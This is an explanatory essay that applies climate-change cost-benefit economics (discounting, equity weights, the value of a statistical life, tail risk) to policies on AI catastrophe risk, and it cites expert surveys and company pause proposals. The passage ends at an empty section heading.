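# Cost-benefit analysis of AI risk: what climate economics teaches about catastrophe, discounting and unequal harm

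## Background: how economists weigh a catastrophe against the cost of preventing it

Cost-benefit analysis is a method of judging a policy by adding up its expected gains and losses, in money or welfare, and comparing the totals. Governments use it for dams, speed limits and pollution rules, where the losses are familiar and earlier estimates of them usually exist. Since 2023 a few economists have applied it to the possibility that artificial intelligence (AI) kills everyone or permanently escapes human control. Many of the tools they use, and most of the arguments about those tools, come from the economics of climate change.

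An agency deciding on an AI safety measure has to compare a cost it would pay now with a reduction in the chance of disaster. The reduction is probably small, and nobody knows how small. AI systems also already harm people, such as job applicants rejected by faulty screening software, and money spent on preventing a future disaster cannot also go to them.

Even the amount by which a safety measure would reduce the risk is hard to estimate. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, modelled a rule that makes a leading AI company put its computing power into safety research before it builds stronger models. The scenario takes its inputs from a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project. Under the most pessimistic view of safety research for which the plan still works, customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of AI services, and the chance of an irreversible loss of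 human control falls from 75 percent to 8 percent. The 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) expected "pragmatic" measures to reduce the chance of a catastrophic outcome from misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend) by only about 8 percentage points, to 9 percent. The two sources look at different measures, so their estimates don't really conflict, but an agency would still have to choose a number. It would then need a way to judge whether the reduction in risk is worth the cost. Gan reports lost services and risk side by side without converting one into the other, which is what cost-benefit analysis tries to do.

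Climate economists faced the same problem first. Cutting emissions costs money today, the benefits arrive over a century or two, the worst outcomes are unlikely and unprecedented, and much of the damage falls on poor people. Some doubted that economics could handle it. Nicholas Stern, in *Ethics, Equity and the Economics of Climate Change*, called climate change a problem of risk management on an immense scale, far outside the standard techniques, which mostly deal with marginal changes. In his lecture *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026), the economist and minister Andrew Leigh made a similar complaint about extinction risk. But he argued against abandoning cost-benefit analysis, because without it nobody has a disciplined way to estimate how large the loss would be.

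### Expected value and the worth of a dollar

The simplest form of the method multiplies each outcome by its probability and adds up the results to get an expected value. A 1 percent chance of losing $10 billion is an expected loss of $100 million. A measure that halves the chance is worth $50 million, so an agency should pay $30 million for it but not $70 million.

This treats every dollar alike, and dollars are not alike. Someone living on $2,000 a year who loses $500 may go hungry. Someone on $50,000 postpones a holiday. Economists therefore convert money into utility, a measure of how much good a person gets from consumption (spending on goods and services). The usual formula is

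u(c) = c^(1−η) / (1−η)

where c is a person's yearly consumption. The symbol η (eta) is the elasticity of marginal utility: how fast the value of an extra dollar falls as a person gets richer. At η = 1 the formula would divide by zero, and economists use the logarithm of c instead. Marginal utility, the good that one extra dollar does, is the slope of the curve, which works out as c^(−η).

In the two-person example, $50,000 is 25 times $2,000, so an extra dollar does 25^η times as much good for the poorer person. At η = 0 it does the same good for both, and the analysis goes back to counting plain dollars. At η = 1 it does 25 times as much good for the poorer person, and at η = 2 it does 625 times as much. Taken literally, η = 2 means that a policy that takes $600 from the richer person to deliver $1 to the poorer one is an improvement.

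There is good reason for caution about the weights at very low incomes. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Distributional weighting in benefit cost analysis is practical and effective* (2025) argues for scaling up effects on poorer Americans until a dollar's worth of impact represents the same welfare whoever receives it. But it caps the multiplier at 5, which a household reaches at an income of about $14,000 after taxes and benefits. According to the paper, researchers know little about marginal utility below that level or above about $140,000. The factor of 625 at $2,000 a year follows from the formula and has not been measured.

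Values of η above 1 also limit how much utility people can gain from wealth. At η = 2, raising income from $50,000 to $500,000 a year delivers 90 percent of the utility that any increase from $50,000, however large, could deliver. The economic case for taking risks with AI depends on vast increases in income. In *The AI Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asked how large a one-time risk of killing everyone a society should accept in return for growth of 10 percent a year. In his later slides (Jones 2025), the answer is 33 percent at η = 1 and 2 percent or less at η = 2 or 3. If AI also halves death rates, the cutoff rises to about 25 percent even at η = 3, because the utility gained from longer life is not limited in the same way.

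### Valuing a risk of death

An analysis of a deadly catastrophe needs an exchange rate between money and the risk of dying. Economists use the value of a statistical life (VSL), which is what people pay for a small cut in their risk of death, divided by the size of the cut. It does not put a price on any particular person. Suppose 100,000 people each pay $100 for a device that lowers their risk of death by 1 in 100,000. Together they pay $10 million and can expect one fewer death, so their VSL is $10 million.

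US agencies use about $10 million or a little more. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, applied the figure to an AI catastrophe that kills everyone:

$10,000,000 × 1% = $100,000

So the average American should be willing to pay $100,000 to remove a 1 percent risk of dying this way. That is more than a year of US output per head, which is around $86,000 according to Gilson (2026), who profiled the work for Stanford. But the payment protects the rest of a person's life, perhaps forty years. Spread over two decades, it is $5,000 a year, or roughly 6 percent of output per head. The $100,000 assumes the money would remove the whole risk, which nobody can promise, but it also leaves out the benefit to everyone not yet born.

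Multiplying the VSL by the size of a risk overstates what people would pay to avoid large risks. The VSL is estimated from choices about tiny risks, and almost nobody could pay $10 million to escape certain death. Willingness to pay falls short of the multiplied figure because each further dollar a person gives up hurts more than the last, an effect captured by η. Even for a 1 percent risk, the multiplication gives $100,000, which is more than a year's income. Jones's full model allows for this by letting the marginal utility of consumption rise as spending on prevention rises.

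Economists also use VSL to correct a defect in the utility formula. At η = 2 the formula gives a negative number at every income. This doesn't affect comparisons between incomes, where only differences count, but it would make death, scored at zero, better than any life. Modellers therefore add a constant to the formula and use VSL to set how much better than death an ordinary life is. The March 2025 draft of *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) divides a VSL of $10 million by average yearly consumption of $56,000, which makes an average American's remaining life worth about 180 years of consumption.

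### Pricing a tonne of carbon

The harm from burning a tonne of coal spreads over the whole planet and several centuries, so climate economists use integrated assessment models, which join a model of the economy to a model of the climate to estimate damages and find the best policy. The best known is DICE, the Dynamic Integrated model of Climate and the Economy, which William Nordhaus of Yale University built in the early 1990s. In DICE, production emits carbon dioxide, which builds up in the atmosphere and warms the planet. The amount of warming depends on the climate sensitivity, the eventual rise in temperature from a doubling of carbon dioxide. A damage function converts the warming into lost output, and society divides the remaining output between consumption, investment and cutting emissions. The best policy is the path of emissions cuts that gives the highest total utility, with later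 utility counting for somewhat less.

The same model produces the social cost of carbon, the money value of the harm done by emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. A modeller runs the model twice, with slightly more carbon dioxide emitted in the second run, and sums the difference in future consumption, converted to its present value. An agency weighing a rule on car engines can then multiply the social cost of carbon by the tonnes of emissions the rule would prevent, without modelling the climate damage itself.

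Conte and Kelly (2021), in *Understanding the Improbable*, a survey of research on extreme outcomes in environmental economics, report simulations that ran the DICE model with many possible values of the climate sensitivity. Varying that one input gave a 2020 social cost of carbon with a mean of about $29 a tonne and a standard deviation of $23.48, or 81 percent of the mean. The damage function is even more uncertain. Conte and Kelly point out that there is little or no data on how most economies would perform after warming of 7°C or more, which is the range where a catastrophe would lie.

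AI has no obvious equivalent of the tonne of carbon dioxide. Gan's model is structured fairly similarly to a climate model. Computing power raises the capability of AI systems, capability raises the monthly chance of catastrophe, and a stock of safety knowledge lowers that chance. Gan traces this approach to environmental economists who studied disasters whose probability depends on something the planner controls. But the model has no damage function, so it produces a probability rather than a price, as DICE does.

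### One number, three jobs

The standard model uses η for three attitudes that people ordinarily keep apart: aversion to risk, aversion to inequality between generations, and aversion to inequality between people alive now. The second determines how much a dollar should count if it goes to descendants who will probably be richer. The table shows what several values of η imply for all three.

| η | Largest share of income worth staking on an even chance of doubling it | Worth today of $1 for someone living 100 years from now, if incomes grow 2% a year | Good done by $1 at $2,000 a year, relative to $1 at $50,000 |
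|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 14 cents | 25 times |
| 1.5 | 40% | 5 cents | 125 times |
| 2 | 33% | 2 cents | 625 times |
| 3 | 24% | 0.3 cents | 15,625 times |

The third column gives welfare equal weight whenever it occurs. A future dollar is worth less there only because growth of 2 percent a year makes people about seven times richer in a century, so an extra dollar benefits them less.

Suppose an analyst raises η from 1 to 2 out of concern for today's poor. The last column rises 25-fold, as intended. But the same change cuts the present value of a dollar in a hundred years from 14 cents to 2, which removes much of the case for spending now to spare later generations a loss. Someone who wants to favour the poor and also protect the future cannot do both by raising η. The discount rate, the weights on rich and poor, and the value of avoiding a catastrophe therefore cannot be chosen separately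 as long as they all depend on the same η.

Economists have a reasonable argument for using one curve for inequality between people, inequality between generations, and risk. If the curve measures how much good a dollar does at each income, it should not matter whether two incomes belong to two neighbours, to a grandmother and her grandson, or to one person in a lucky and an unlucky year. A strict utilitarian, who cares only about the sum of welfare, would find it hard to reject this argument.

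Most people do not seem to think this way. *Siblings, not triplets* (Atkinson, Dietz and colleagues, 2009) surveyed over 3,000 people about risk, inequality between people and inequality over time, and found that their attitudes to the three were only weakly correlated. *Diminishing Marginal Utility Revisited* (Kimball, Reck and colleagues, 2024) reports hypothetical choices put to 278 Americans in 2005. One question was whether $1,000 for a family like the respondent's would make a bigger difference than $4,000 for a family with twice the income. (Someone who finds the two equal has an η of 2, since 2² = 4.) Others concerned safe and risky jobs, the timing of purchases, and gifts to grown-up children. The median η ran from 0.6 to 13.2 depending on the question. The correlation between aversion to risk and aversion to inequality was about 0.3, and attitudes to timing were almost uncorrelated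 with anything else.

Kimball and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was small and their questions were hard, so the exact values deserve little trust. The lack of agreement between the measures is harder to dismiss, because the larger survey also suggests it. Since around 1990 economists have had formulas that separate risk from timing, and financial economists use them routinely. An analyst who sticks with a single η should at least vary it in one role at a time, to see which of the three judgments produces the result.

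### From climate to AI

Equity weights came out of a dispute in the mid-1990s. Estimates of climate damage had put a lower money value on deaths in poor countries than in rich ones, and a 1995 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change drew angry protests for using them. Christian Azar and Thomas Sterner in 1996, and Samuel Fankhauser, Richard Tol and David Pearce in 1997, responded with multipliers that give more weight to harm the poorer the person affected. Equity weights have since spread well beyond climate, and Hammitt (2026) notes in *Judging Social Priority and the Marginal Utility of Income Among Individuals* that weighted analysis is receiving increased attention.

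The Stern Review (2006), which Nicholas Stern led for the British government, called for strong and early cuts in emissions. Nordhaus and others traced much of that conclusion to its low discount rate. Weitzman (2009) argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* that the dispute over discounting might matter less than the small chance of catastrophe. As a rough guess, Weitzman put the probability of eventual warming above 10°C at 5 percent and above 20°C at 1 percent, and called such figures "wildly uncertain". The paper's central result, the dismal theorem, is that under certain kinds of uncertainty the expected loss from catastrophe is unbounded.

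The first cost-benefit model of AI catastrophe was Jones's *The AI Dilemma*, a working paper in 2023 and a journal article in 2024. Jones's work on how much to spend on prevention followed in 2025. That year, Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner weighed explosive growth against extinction and found cases in which people would prefer that nobody develop the technology. In a 2026 paper with earlier versions going back several years, Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner asked whether faster growth might get humanity through a dangerous period sooner. Gan's paper on pacing rules came out in November 2026.

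## Define the policy, the baseline and whose losses count

The social cost of carbon is the monetary value of the damage from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide on top of what the world already emits. One tonne barely changes the economy or the climate, so the same value can be applied to every tonne that a modest rule prevents. Carbon dioxide also mixes through the whole atmosphere, so a tonne emitted in Ohio does the same damage as a tonne emitted in Shanxi.

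AI has no equivalent of the tonne of carbon dioxide. An hour on a powerful chip might be used for a weather forecast or for a system that nobody can control. A percentage point of catastrophe risk is a better candidate for a unit, and Jones's $100,000 per American is in effect its price, but inspectors can't measure the risk from a data centre as they can measure smoke from a chimney. Economists writing about AI have therefore asked the broader questions of whether to develop it at all, when, and how much to spend on making it safe.

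### One more tonne, or a whole technology

In his first paper on AI, Jones looked for the largest risk of extinction worth accepting in return for growth. That kind of analysis can help decide whether to accept the risk, by showing how low it would have to be, but it cannot show which safeguards a regulator should require.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, thinks the question of whether to build AI is badly posed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) compares it to rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, when the people who build and govern AI can change the odds. This seems right as far as it goes. But Amodei also writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, so there must be some level of risk at which the answer becomes no, though the essay doesn't specify it.

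"When" is the question behind a proposal from the AI Futures Project to put off superintelligence until 2040, which Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July. Some rough arithmetic shows what such a proposal has to establish. Suppose AI would raise everyone's consumption by 10 percent as soon as it arrived. Waiting a year then costs each person a tenth of a year's consumption. In Jones's figures an average American's remaining life is worth about 180 years of consumption, so the wait pays if it lowers the chance of everyone dying by 0.1/180, or about 0.06 percentage points. Now suppose AI would also halve death rates. A little under 1 percent of Americans die each year, so a year's wait costs the average person almost half a percentage point of extra risk, and the cut in catastrophe risk has to cover that too. (This overstates the cost somewhat, because most of those who die are old and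 have fewer years to lose.)

Lives saved by medicine matter far more to the timing than income does. The calculation assumes somebody uses the year to make AI safer. If nobody does, the delay mostly postpones the same risk.

The closest match to climate practice is to ask how much to spend on AI safety. The analyst takes AI development as given and raises spending until the last dollar buys only a dollar's worth of risk reduction. This requires an estimate of how much each extra dollar lowers the risk, which nobody has measured.

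Some governments price carbon without valuing the damage it does. *Social Cost of Carbon* (2020), a review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, describes how Britain and France start from an emissions target and set the price at the cost of cutting the last tonne needed to reach it. An AI regulator could similarly set a ceiling on the chance of catastrophe and look for the cheapest way to stay under it. Nobody would then have to put a value on human extinction, although whoever set the ceiling would implicitly make much the same judgment.

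### What would have happened anyway

The benefit of a policy is the difference between the world with it and the world without it. The world without it is the baseline, which the analyst has to construct. The US estimates of the social cost of carbon assume that emissions follow existing trends with no new policies, according to GAO. If other countries cut emissions deeply instead, each remaining tonne would probably do less harm, and the official estimate would be too high.

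Other people's reactions belong in the baseline too. If Europe taxes the carbon from its steelworks, some production moves to countries without a tax, and Europe's lower demand for coal makes coal cheaper for everyone else. Economists call the resulting rise in emissions elsewhere leakage. If a country cuts 100 tonnes and emissions elsewhere rise by 20, the leakage rate is 20 percent and the net cut is 80 tonnes. Agencies don't always estimate leakage fully. The US Environmental Protection Agency acknowledged in its analysis of a power plant rule that it had not projected the rule's full impact on international trade and the location of production (EPA 2019).

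On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text. Anthropic mainly wanted to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. No incident had prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

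A day later the AI Futures Project published its estimate of the effect in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026). In its model, the pause postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. Three days out of 42 is 7 percent.

Much of the 93 percent offset probably happens inside Anthropic rather than through leakage to rivals, since Lifland stresses that the company is not stopping its research and development. In the same way, a power company might close one coal plant and run its others harder. A different rule might do much better. Amodei also proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new frontier model to improve later ones, and committed Anthropic to 14 days as an experiment. Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait, if it applied throughout the coming acceleration, would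 delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that superintelligence would arrive 37 days later with a 14-day wait and 126 days later with a 60-day wait. The wait recurs with every new model, so its effects add up, even though researchers carry on with the best model already in use. Both sets of estimates come from the AI Futures Project's model, so their rough agreement does little to confirm either.

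The benefit of the pause also includes the better security and alignment that Amodei wanted the six weeks for, which are not part of Lifland's two to three days of delay. A cost-benefit analysis would need an estimate of how much that work lowers the probability of catastrophe, and nobody has published one. The result also depends on whether Anthropic would have paused anyway. Archimedes, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining a generation of models and would have spent those weeks on later training stages regardless. If so, the pause was already part of the baseline and its benefit is close to zero.

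Leakage can also run the other way. Amodei argues that responsible practices spread because recruits tell other companies why they chose Anthropic. If so, when one company slows down carefully, caution across the industry might rise by more than that company's own contribution, though the evidence is mostly Amodei's own experience of hiring. But *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), also by Amodei, warns that declining to build AI "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), signed by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, describes every company and country as "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Lifland thinks getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably need an international agreement.

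"Slow down AI" is too vague a policy to analyse. One company waiting six weeks, all American companies waiting, and America and China waiting together have different baselines and very different leakage.

### Counting damage at home or everywhere

The official US social cost of carbon is a well-documented example of what happens when a government changes whose losses it counts. In 2008 a federal appeals court ruled that regulators had acted arbitrarily by giving no money value to carbon cuts in a fuel economy rule. The Obama administration set up an interagency working group to produce a single set of figures, and every administration since has revised or withdrawn them. The table draws on GAO and the Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025), and all values are for a tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in 2030.

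| Estimate | Damage counted | Discount rate | Value per tonne | Dollars of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obama, 2010 | Worldwide | 2.5% | $50 | 2007 |
| Obama, 2016 | Worldwide | 3% | $60 | 2018 |
| Trump, 2019 | United States only | 3% | $8 | 2016 |
| Trump, 2019 | United States only | 7% | $1 | 2016 |
| Biden, 2021 | Worldwide | 2.5% | $89 | 2020 |
| Biden, 2023 | Worldwide | 2.5% | $140 | 2020 |
| Biden, 2023 | Worldwide | 1.5% | $380 | 2020 |
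| Trump, 2025 | None | None | No official value | |

Inflation explains a little of the movement, since the rows are in dollars from different years. The rest comes from scope, discounting and new research.

The narrower scope and the higher discount rate contributed about equally to the first fall. GAO's figures for a tonne emitted in 2020 split that fall into steps. Worldwide damage at a 3 percent rate came to $50, counting only damage within US borders cut that to $7, and raising the rate to 7 percent cut it to $1. The narrower scope therefore divided the estimate by about seven. The higher rate divided it by about six, judging by the EPA's estimate of the 2025 climate benefits of its power plant rule, which was $81 million at 3 percent and $13 million at 7 percent. Comparing these factors is fairer than comparing dollar amounts, which depend on the order of the steps. Scope accounts for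 $43 of the $49 fall if it changes first, but only about $7 if the rate changes first, assuming the higher rate shrinks worldwide damage in the same proportion.

The Biden administration reversed both choices. It also updated the science and the method of discounting, which raised the 2030 value from $89 to $140 at the same 2.5 percent rate. Lowering the rate to 1.5 percent then multiplied the value by 2.7. The middle estimate, at 2 percent, was $210 for a tonne emitted in 2024, according to the Institute for Policy Integrity, a research centre that recommends the 2023 values. Some of this increase reflects a trend in the literature. *Estimates of the social cost of carbon have increased over time* (Tol, 2022) analysed 5,905 published estimates from 207 papers and compared those that used the same rate of pure time preference. At 3 percent, the average rose from $33 per tonne of carbon in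 2007–2013 to $146 in 2018–2022 (about $9 to $40 per tonne of carbon dioxide). The averages at 2 percent and at zero also more than quadrupled, but the average at 1 percent fell.

President Trump's order of 20 January 2025 disbanded the working group again and withdrew its estimates. In May, Jeffrey Clark, the acting head of the White House office that reviews regulations, sent agencies instructions titled *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154*. Clark (2025) expects the occasions for putting a money value on greenhouse gases to be "few to none". He says that agencies should normally look only at domestic effects when a statute requires them to consider the emissions. If a court requires them to count tonnes, they should do so without putting a money value on them.

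The EPA applied the policy in 2025, when it proposed repealing carbon limits on power plants and put no value on the climate damage in its analysis, as E&E News reported in *EPA leaves social cost of carbon on the cutting-room floor*. Resources for the Future, an environmental economics institute, estimated that the repeal would cause climate and health damage worth 4 to 8 times the savings in compliance costs. In September 2026 the EPA moved to eliminate the limits, according to CBS News' *EPA to eliminate limits on climate pollution from power plants*.

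Clark's reason, according to the guidance, was that monetary estimates of climate damage are so uncertain that setting them beside firmer costs would mislead the public. Anyone who distrusts estimates of AI catastrophe could make the same argument, with more justification. But leaving damage out of the total in practice counts it as zero. The court in 2008 had rejected a plea of uncertainty on these grounds, and the Congressional Research Service's *Social Costs of Carbon/Greenhouse Gases* quotes its finding that the value of cutting carbon "is certainly not zero". Reporting a wide range would have addressed Clark's worry about false precision without treating the damage as zero.

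The case for counting only domestic losses is partly democratic and partly strategic. American taxpayers and customers bear the costs, and the government's 2003 guidance on regulatory analysis, which the 2025 order restored, directs agencies to focus on citizens and residents. Texas officials told GAO that the worldwide figure had made a power plant rule look beneficial when it might have left the United States worse off. Montana's utility regulator objected that other large emitters had made only "anemic" commitments, so the United States would pay for cuts while others benefited without doing their share. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, also wants regulators to weigh domestic costs against domestic benefits.

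Supporters of a worldwide count answer that counting only national damage is self-defeating. Canadian officials told GAO that if every country did so, much of the damage would appear in nobody's analysis. Other countries' responses can also change the result of a domestic count. If a measure costs $20 a tonne, and each tonne does $50 of damage worldwide and $7 in the United States, the measure passes a worldwide count and fails a domestic one. But if other countries respond to each tonne the United States cuts by cutting two more, Americans avoid $21 of damage for their $20, and the measure passes the domestic count too. Much therefore depends on whether other countries reciprocate, which is a hard factual question. People who think foreigners' losses matter in themselves will want the worldwide count either way.

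The $7 estimate was probably too low even for someone who cares only about Americans. The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine advised in 2017 that existing models left out ways that damage abroad affects the United States, such as migration and political instability. The EPA also treated costs and benefits inconsistently. It acknowledged that foreign owners of American firms bore some of the compliance costs it counted, but its main analysis left out the benefits to foreigners.

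Whether to count losses nationally or globally matters less for an AI catastrophe that kills everyone than it does for carbon. Suppose a safety rule costs $1 billion a year, or about $3 for each American. With a VSL of $10 million, the rule is worth having if it lowers each American's yearly risk of death by at least 3 in 10 million. Counting everyone on Earth at the same VSL would reduce that threshold about 24-fold, to roughly 1 in 80 million. Almost anyone who believes the rule reduces the risk at all would accept it on either count. The choice matters more for AI's present harms. A national count would leave out, for example, injuries to workers abroad who mine the minerals for chips or label disturbing material for training.

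### What governments have counted for AI

Official assessments of AI rules have so far counted costs much more thoroughly than benefits. The European Commission's impact assessment for its proposed AI Act, published in April 2021, estimated that compliance would cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for an average "high-risk" system worth €170,000, such as software for hiring or credit decisions. Verification could add €3,000 to €7,500, and users might spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight. The Commission described the benefits, mainly fewer threats to safety and fundamental rights, but did not estimate their total value in euros. It treated discrimination as a matter of rights and did not estimate how gains or losses would fall on richer and poorer people. It did not assess the loss of human control over AI. The assessment also did not cover the Act's obligations for the most powerful general-purpose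 models, the part of the law most relevant to catastrophic risk, because lawmakers added them during later negotiations.

In 2024, California's privacy agency estimated the costs and benefits, in dollars, of a package of rules on automated decision-making, cybersecurity audits and privacy risk assessments. It estimated direct costs of about $3.5 billion in the first year and benefits rising from $1.5 billion in 2027 to $66.3 billion in 2036, all from reduced cybercrime. The agency discussed fairer treatment of people who face automated decisions about jobs or housing, but did not count it in the total. A reader who saw only the totals might think the automated decision-making rules had benefits greater than their costs, when the estimated benefits came from the cybersecurity audits. The agency later narrowed the rules, which lowered their cost.

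California's law on frontier AI models, SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks. It defines these as risks of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. That threshold is far below extinction, and ordinary tools such as the value of a statistical life would work reasonably well for losses of that size. But the legislature's fiscal analyses, as is usual for a bill, covered the law's costs to state agencies and did not estimate how many deaths it might prevent.

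## Estimate the probability of catastrophe

A safety policy lowers the probability of catastrophe, p, and the analyst needs to estimate p with and without the policy. Climate economists similarly needed to estimate the chance of extreme warming. They could start from physics, but their estimates for the worst outcomes still depended heavily on judgment.

### Where the long tail comes from

Doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would warm the planet by about 1.2°C if nothing else changed. Other things do change. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat, and melting ice uncovers darker ground, which absorbs more sunlight. Suppose every degree of warming causes a further g degrees through feedbacks like these. The original 1.2°C then adds 1.2 × g, that extra warming adds 1.2 × g², and so on. As long as g is below 1, the total is

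warming = 1.2 / (1 − g)

The gain, g, is probably somewhere around 0.65, which makes the climate sensitivity about 3.4°C.

A symmetric error in the gain, g, produces a lopsided error in the warming. *Why Is Climate Sensitivity So Unpredictable?* (Roe and Baker, 2007) uses a bell curve for the gain with a mean of 0.65 and a standard deviation of 0.13, typical of climate models. Warming is 2.5°C at one standard deviation below the mean and 5.5°C at one above. At two standard deviations, it is 2.0°C and 13.3°C. As g approaches 1, the denominator approaches zero, so equal steps in g produce larger and larger steps in warming.

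Roe and Baker concluded that better knowledge of the feedbacks would do little to narrow the range. Their formula supports this only in part. If the standard deviation of the gain falls from 0.20 to 0.10, the chance of warming between 4.5°C and 8°C stays at 18 percent, but the chance of more than 8°C, the part that matters for catastrophe, falls from 16 percent to 2 percent. *Why climate sensitivity may not be so unpredictable* (Hannart, Dufresne and Naveau, 2009) kept Roe and Baker's assumptions but rejected their conclusion. Roe and Armour (2011) answered critics who doubted that the distribution was so lopsided.

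### Averaging 22 studies

Weitzman's paper on catastrophic climate change estimated the probability of extreme warming from 22 studies of climate sensitivity cited in the 2007 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). He took the warming that had a 5 percent chance of being exceeded in each study and averaged these values to get 7°C. He therefore put the chance of more than 7°C at about 5 percent. He put the chance of more than 10°C at about 1 percent, based on a glance at the upper ends of the distributions.

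Weitzman's rough guess of a 5 percent chance of exceeding 10°C and a 1 percent chance of exceeding 20°C accounts for an additional feedback. Warming could release carbon dioxide and methane from thawing permafrost and other natural stores, which one study estimated would add 0.067 to the gain. A sensitivity of 7°C corresponds to a gain of 0.83, and raising the gain to 0.895 increases the sensitivity to 11.5°C. The same adjustment increases a sensitivity of 10°C to 22.6°C. Weitzman rounded these results down to 10°C and 20°C.

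Nordhaus objected in 2009 to Weitzman's averaging of the studies' upper limits. *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus, 2010) explains that averaging throws away information whenever the studies rest on even partly independent evidence. In its example, one group of 10 measurements and another of 10,000 estimate the same quantity, with upper limits of 0.70 and 0.02 respectively. Averaging the limits gives 0.36, but pooling all 10,010 measurements gives slightly under 0.02. One of the 22 studies had reported an infinite upper limit, so Weitzman's average would have been infinite too if he had not substituted a finite figure from elsewhere.

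Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, accepted that the best way to combine the studies was unclear. But he thought most climate scientists would regard them as different models with different methods rather than repeated observations from one correct model. He added that he would still find the numbers disturbing even if the objection cut 5 percent to 2 percent.

Pooling studies works when they make separate mistakes, because the mistakes then tend to cancel. If every climate study mishandles clouds in the same way, pooling them produces a narrow range around a wrong answer.

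The estimate also depends heavily on the choice of probability curve. In *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2011) fitted a fat-tailed curve and a thin-tailed curve to the same two points, a 50 percent chance of more than 3°C of warming and a 15 percent chance of more than 4.5°C. The fat-tailed curve put the chance of 10°C or more at 1.4 percent, and the thin-tailed one put it at 0.00007 percent. Analysts cannot determine which curve to use from observations near the middle of the range.

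Later evidence has mostly favoured a thinner tail. Wagner and Zeckhauser (2018) noted that the IPCC's "likely" range of 1.5–4.5°C, which has at least a two-thirds chance of containing the true value, had lasted almost four decades. *Summary for Policymakers* (Allan, Arias and colleagues, 2021), part of the IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report, narrowed it to 2.5–4°C and gave a "very likely" range of 2–5°C, with at least a 90 percent chance. If the remaining probability splits evenly, the chance of more than 5°C is at most about 5 percent, whereas Weitzman put about 5 percent above 7°C. The IPCC narrowed the range by combining several lines of evidence, which is closer to Nordhaus's approach. But it has only medium confidence in the 5°C limit, and its range leaves out some of the slow carbon releases that produced Weitzman's highest figures.

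More data might not have settled the argument between Nordhaus and Weitzman. Dethier, in *Methodologies of Uncertainty*, points out that both accepted that nobody knew how unlikely the worst outcomes were. Nordhaus, at least in 2007, took this as a reason to leave them out of the calculation, while Weitzman took it as a reason to include them. Economists face the same choice over AI, with less evidence to help them.

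### What people who study AI expect

There is no formula like 1.2 / (1 − g) for AI catastrophe, so researchers have mostly asked people for their opinions.

In autumn 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. The median researcher gave a 5 percent chance that AI causes human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, within 100 years (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, January 2024). A newer survey found that more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development (Sandle, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, November 2026). This second result doesn't provide a probability estimate, because a researcher could hold that policy view whether they put the probability of catastrophe at 1 percent or 50 percent.

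The Forecasting Research Institute has asked more specific questions. In 2022 it ran a tournament for 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. Hadshar, writing with the institute, reports that the participants went through four stages of forecasting and discussion. The institute's current panel began with 339 experts from industry, academia and policy (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). For the panel's ninth wave, the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines the event to be forecast as a catastrophe directly caused by AI that kills more than 10 percent of the world's population. The experts put the chance at 0.3 percent by 2030 and 2 percent by 2050, according to the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

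| Who answered | Event | Deadline | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment from AI | 100 years | Median 5%, mean 14% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | The same outcome, caused by human inability to control AI | None | Median 10%, mean 19% |
| AI experts in the tournament, 2022 | Extinction from AI | 2100 | Median 3% |
| Superforecasters in the tournament, 2022 | Extinction from AI | 2100 | Median 0.38% |
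| Expert panel, 2026 | AI kills more than 10% of people | 2050 | 2% |

Some prominent people in the field give much higher figures. Amodei told an Axios event in September 2025 that there was a 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly". The institute reports that he puts the chance of human extinction in the next few decades at 25 percent, but his phrase could cover outcomes well short of extinction. Paul Christiano helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that he sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term, but "meaningful" is too vague to use in a calculation.

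### Why the estimates differ

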